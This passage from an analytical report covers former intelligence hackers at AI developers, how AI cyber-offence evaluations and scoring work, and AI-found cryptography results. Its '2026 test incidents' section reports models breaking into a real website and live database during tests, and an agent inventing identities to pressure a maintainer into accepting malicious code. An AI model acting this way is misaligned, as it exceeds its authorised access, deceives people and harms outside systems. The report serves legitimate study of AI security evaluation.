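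| Rob Joyce, adviser to OpenAI | Head of TAO | Whether he was ever certified as an operator |
| Paul Nakasone, OpenAI board | Head of the NSA and Cyber Command | What classified knowledge he draws on as a director |
| Adam Beaumont, formerly AISI | GCHQ's chief AI officer | Most of his earlier government career, which began in 2007 |
| OpenAI's hires from the CIA | CIA | Their names, number and former jobs |

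If agency hackers include people who built the tools, the count might be above zero. Aitel, who is known for offensive security research, is a plausible candidate, as are Lahav and Nevo. But "computer scientist" covers many jobs at the NSA, and service in Unit 8200 need not involve hacking.

AI developers may employ former operators even though none has been confirmed. If thirty people leave TAO each year and one in ten goes to an AI developer, nine would have moved in three years. Spread across several companies with thousands of employees, they would be easy to miss.

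Probably between a handful and a few dozen former operators have joined AI developers and evaluators, but that is a guess. If a hundred had joined, a few would probably have said so by now, since former NSA staff often mention the agency when they start companies, and researchers at AI developers publish papers and speak at conferences under their own names.

Nobody has published a headcount, partly because those who could produce one have little reason to. The agencies keep their former operators' names secret, and the AI developers do not report where their staff used to work. Employment trackers such as Revelio rely on publicly visible information, and Transformer notes that Beaumont, like many people from intelligence, has little presence online. Someone whose online profile lists only "Department of Defense" could have been an operator or an accountant.

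Deciding whom to count is also difficult. An operator who left the NSA, spent ten years at a contractor and then joined Anthropic would appear in most records as a hire from the contractor. An adviser who works for OpenAI two days a month might appear as an employee of a consulting firm. AI developers could solve much of this problem by asking their staff about past agency work and publishing a total without names, if the agencies did not object.

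### What developers gain, and the risk of divided loyalty

The most obvious benefit of hiring agency veterans is better protection. AI developers hold model files and research that foreign governments want to steal, and someone who has planned such thefts can examine a company's network as a thief would. Huxiu reports a test in which it took only 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting notes and salary information through a third party's system, a route a former operator would probably have tried first.

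Veterans can also make tests of AI models more realistic, since they know how real networks and their defenders behave. An evaluator without access to classified information can't directly compare a model's abilities with those of a state's own hackers, and a former operator's judgment may be the closest available substitute.

The objections are mostly about whom these people work for. Roytburg (2024) reported that Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, responded to Nakasone's appointment by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. Snowden said there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a company's board. He has inside knowledge of the agency, but the appointment by itself does not show that the NSA gained access to anything. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to want Nakasone, because it is an attractive target for hackers.

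The search for software flaws could create a more specific conflict. Suppose an AI agent finds a serious flaw in a router used in offices worldwide. The router's maker needs to know so that it can write a fix, but an intelligence agency might want to use the flaw for a few months first. A veteran handling the report would know this without the agency having to ask. OpenAI does not hold software makers to rigid disclosure deadlines, which gives them time to fix flaws properly but would also make a deliberate delay harder to spot. There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI developer has held back a flaw for an agency.

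Israeli veterans who still do reserve duty raise a similar question. If a tester returned to Unit 8200 each year, the unit would have an obvious interest in what the tester had learned about American models. Calcalist does not say whether Irregular's founders still serve.

Officials who expect a job at an AI developer may treat it gently while still in government. OpenAI hired Driscoll two months after he resigned as Secretary of the Army. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the move could raise concerns about a conflict of interest. This concern applies much more to senior officials who award contracts or write rules than to operators, who do neither.

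A background in intelligence also does not guarantee loyalty to an employer. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency before he stole from Trenchant. An AI developer that hires former spies to monitor its staff still needs to monitor those hires. Ma quotes Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, as saying that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds the supply. Companies rushing to fill these jobs may be tempted to check a candidate's record less carefully when most of it is classified.

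## What tests of AI hacking ability show about private expertise

AI developers don't publish how many former operators they employ, but the people who test the models for hacking ability publish a good deal about their methods. Building a realistic test takes some knowledge of real attacks, so the tests are evidence of what private experts know as well as what models can do.

### Puzzles, scenarios and ranges

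The earliest tests used multiple-choice questions, and later ones used puzzles from hacking contests, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these puzzles and ranks them by how long the first human team took to solve each one, from two minutes to 25 hours, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

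Hacking puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they have become too easy for AI models. In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in contests meant mainly for people, and it often finished in the top quarter but behind the best teams. Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level puzzles set by AISI, the British government's testing institute. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Puzzles also leave out most of what a real intrusion involves, because the solver knows there is a flaw to find and nobody is trying to catch the intruder.

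Scenarios join several steps together. For Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, staff study a real incident, work out which decisions the attacker faced, and build a new network where the model faces similar decisions. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or a recording of a meeting from which it has to extract login details. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

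A cyber range is an even larger test. AISI's range "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

To compare models with people, AISI labels each task in its puzzle suite with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. From these times it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a doubling of the best models' horizon every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then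 solved the six longest tasks, including one that takes an expert 12 hours, on every attempt, so the suite could no longer show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

None of these results measures cyber uplift directly. To do that, an evaluator would have to give people the same task with and without the model and compare how they did. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress that evaluators need such studies as well as automated tests (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Testing the model alone is a fair substitute if the user is a beginner who contributes little, but it is a poor guide to how much an expert gains.

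Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources they assume an attacker already has. Developers can base those assumptions on cases if the attacker is a criminal gang, but they mostly have to guess what the NSA or its Chinese counterpart has.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ, helped review its security. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders did not plant a way in, although they had done so in "The Last Ones".

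*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which each model started with no login details on a machine that could reach the network. AISI told the model only its target, which was the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account on the research department's Windows systems. A run succeeded if the model recovered the hash by any route.

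| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had spent five months on the new range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

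The result is strong evidence of the models' skill but weaker evidence of the testers'. Someone who plants a route through a test network for attackers to find must know at least one way to attack it, but Zero Energy's builders needed to know how to defend a network and how to check whether a model had the right hash. As tests move to networks and products without planted flaws, evaluators can measure attacks they could not have carried out themselves.

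AISI lists many reasons not to read the result as a successful attack on a real company. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login details, was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

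The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The next version of the range will have separate tests for breaking in and for moving around inside.

The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That judgement carries some weight because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which carries out hacking itself. But the NCSC's post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is a warning to ordinary organisations, and "step up" most naturally means an improvement on earlier models. The post doesn't show how the Astra models compare with GCHQ's operators.

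### Irregular's results and the weak spot in evasion

Irregular, the testing company whose founders served in Israeli technology units, gave GPT-6 Astra a wider set of tests. The table gives success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, Hard | 17% | 39% |
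| Real products, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-step scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading defences | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that tests models on real products. A model might have to read the messages on a physical phone or run its own code on a current database, and it shows it succeeded by recovering a hidden value. Irregular plants no flaws, so a model may have to find a zero-day. GPT-6 Astra found several, including one in a widely used database that let it run commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox (the restrictions that contain such an attack), so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit.

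Irregular's experts rate the difficulty of each challenge in advance, based on factors such as the software's complexity and how closely others have examined it. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium. Either the experts can't yet predict how hard an undiscovered flaw will be to find, or different things are hard for models than for people. Irregular warns that any single rating can be wrong, and it relies on results across the whole suite. There is no reason to think a former operator would predict much better.

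Evasion barely changed between the two models, while almost everything else improved. The comparison with bomb designers suggested that agencies should keep their lead longest in evasion. The test result supports that only weakly, because it is a single result from one company's tests.

### Which parts of the gap the tests cover

Private evaluators can test skill and many methods without an agency's help. SpecterOps bases its ranges on attacks that its staff carry out in clients' networks, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. AISI does not normally require a high security clearance for its range-building team. Its *Expression of Interest* asks applicants for the government's baseline check and says that only some roles need more. The table shows what evaluators can test in each part of the gap and what they would have to learn from an agency.

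| Part of the gap | What private evaluators can test | What an agency would have to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Finding flaws, writing exploits, crossing a network | How fast its own hackers do the same tasks |
| Methods | Published techniques and those testers use on clients | Techniques that no victim has caught |
| Tools | Whether a model can build software that beats products on sale | What its current implants and exploits can do |
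| Organisation | What a run costs and how well a model plans many steps | How many operations its staff can run at once |
| Targets and results | Very little | How often real operations succeed, and how often someone detects them |

The missing facts affect the scores themselves. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out how the company rates a scenario's difficulty for people before any model attempts it. Its staff score each step for five abilities, including reconnaissance, exploit-writing and operational security, which is roughly the ability to stay hidden. For a step that needs an exploit of difficulty *a* and concealment of difficulty *b*, the formula reduces to:

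step score = ln(e^a + e^b − 1)

The harder of the two tasks, exploitation or concealment, almost entirely determines a step's score. For example, an exploit rated 3.0 with concealment rated 1.9 gives 3.2. A similar formula then combines the steps' scores, and a sixth rating, for planning the whole operation, can add up to two points. A total below 4 means a newcomer to security research could manage the scenario, and a total of 9 or more means it requires the very best researchers.

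If an evaluator gives a step a 3 for the exploit and a 2 for concealment, the overall score is 3.3, which counts as easy. But if foreign defenders are so alert that concealment deserves a 6, the overall score should be 6.0, which means the step needs an experienced researcher. A former operator might know from experience how alert those defenders are, and could enter the 6 without describing any operation. But Irregular has a colleague review the scores before it uses a scenario, and the operator might not be free to answer the colleague's questions.

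Irregular's published example has a related limit because it combines publicly reported methods, which victims or researchers had therefore already detected. It gives a score of 5.4 to a ten-step operation that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian foreign intelligence. Concealment makes almost no difference to the two hardest steps. A scenario based on APT29's undetected operations might get a very different score.

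The scoring system also leaves out malware development, because Irregular regards much of it as ordinary software engineering that other tests cover. That choice makes sense for comparing models, but it means a high score is only weak evidence that a model could build something like TAO's custom implants.

Detection rates are the hardest information to replace. If defenders have five chances to notice an operation, and a model gets past each one 52% of the time, it will finish unnoticed in about 4% of attempts. At 90% per chance, the figure would be 59%. The example is invented, and Irregular's evasion tasks are not stages of one attack, but it shows how much depends on the detection rate, which only an agency has for its own operations. A former operator who remembers the rate can't disclose it, and it may be years out of date.

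Evaluators are also short of time. Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a developer releases a model, according to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. That is too little time to find out whether a model could stay hidden for six months. AISI and Irregular have both discussed improving tests of evasion by adding live monitoring or penalties for setting off alerts. Such tests would show whether a model can beat defences that private companies buy and understand.

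Governments could fill in more of the right-hand column. US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. A classified test could use the NSA's own success rates as its baseline, but nobody outside would see the comparison. In the same article, David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, says that public tests had become useless to his company by late 2025 and that evaluators are very far from measuring danger in a real environment.

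### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed stemmed from the same problem in one of Irregular's test environments, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

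The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers gave the company a made-up name without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. In fewer than one in 10,000 simulations, often after hundreds of steps, a model treated the real site as part of the exercise. Models exploited flaws in the site, extracted login details and got into a live database. OpenAI blamed a configuration error for its models' access to the internet. Irregular told Calcalist that it sometimes allows internet access on purpose because real attackers have it.

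AISI also had an incident, in which agents it had given internet access took 19 unauthorised actions involving real outside systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they run (AISI, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*).

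These incidents mostly concern how to run tests safely. Checking whether anyone owns a domain name and blocking a test machine's internet access take no hacking skill. The models generally got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so the incidents aren't evidence of exceptional hacking ability.

They may show a little about organisation. A former operator, used to working with lawyers and targeteers, would probably have asked for a list of permitted addresses before the first run. Evaluators either lacked that habit or accepted some risk to make their tests realistic. AISI works with the NCSC and still had an incident, so links with an agency did not prevent the problem.

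### AI as a substitute for veterans

If AI is helping private experts catch up, one would expect late, widely shared gains, and the test results fit that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at one range, but by December two newer models had solved it. People changing jobs could hardly have produced such a jump in five months. Agency veterans may have helped train the models, but no developer has said so.

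The gains also spread quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in hacking tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that the gap may not stay this short for the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If it does, a private researcher with no ties to agency hackers will be able to run a model close to GPT-6.2 Astra in hacking ability, without its safeguards, by the middle of 2027.

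Real attacks have changed less than the test results. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. At least among those who have been caught, organisation has improved more than skill or methods.

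Agencies can use the same models as private experts, so AI makes both more capable. It should still narrow the gap between them in finding flaws and writing exploits, because private experts on average had more to learn. An agency would keep the advantage of knowing things that are not in any model's training data, such as which server in a foreign company holds the purchasing records.

### The cryptography results

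Cryptography provides the clearest sign that private laboratories can reach knowledge an agency considers sensitive. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model, and software has checked the proofs. This encryption relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

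The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, an attack that needs n^(log₂ n) steps for a problem of size n would take 2^100 steps at size 1,024 and 2^121 at size 2,048. An attack that needs 2^n steps would go from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048. Choosing bigger keys, the usual remedy, therefore adds much less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack than against an exponential one.

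The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers.

Days later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their 5 December *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the government about weaknesses they found and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They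 said they had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Britain's NCSC distinguishes the lattice papers from unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The unpublished work seems the likelier reason the NSA asked for a pause, since the lattice results were already public.

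The request shows that the NSA considers the research sensitive, but not whether the agency or the companies knew more. The NSA may have already known of the unpublished weaknesses and wanted to keep using them, in which case the companies have partly caught up with knowledge it had kept secret. If the weaknesses were new to the NSA, private laboratories were ahead of it on that point. The agency could also have made the request because it didn't want foreign governments to learn of the weaknesses.

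The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the NSA could delay the spread of such knowledge by months or years at best, even if none of its staff ever left.

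No public evidence shows that agency veterans produced any of these results. Some of the NSA's former cryptographers may well work for AI developers, but Anthropic credits the lattice findings to a model. Cryptography also differs from intrusion, and the methods Joyce described don't depend on breaking a cipher. A model working on a proof can have a computer check every line and then try again, but it has no similar way to check whether a foreign ministry's administrators would have noticed an intruder. Only those administrators and the agencies that have been inside the ministry's networks would know.
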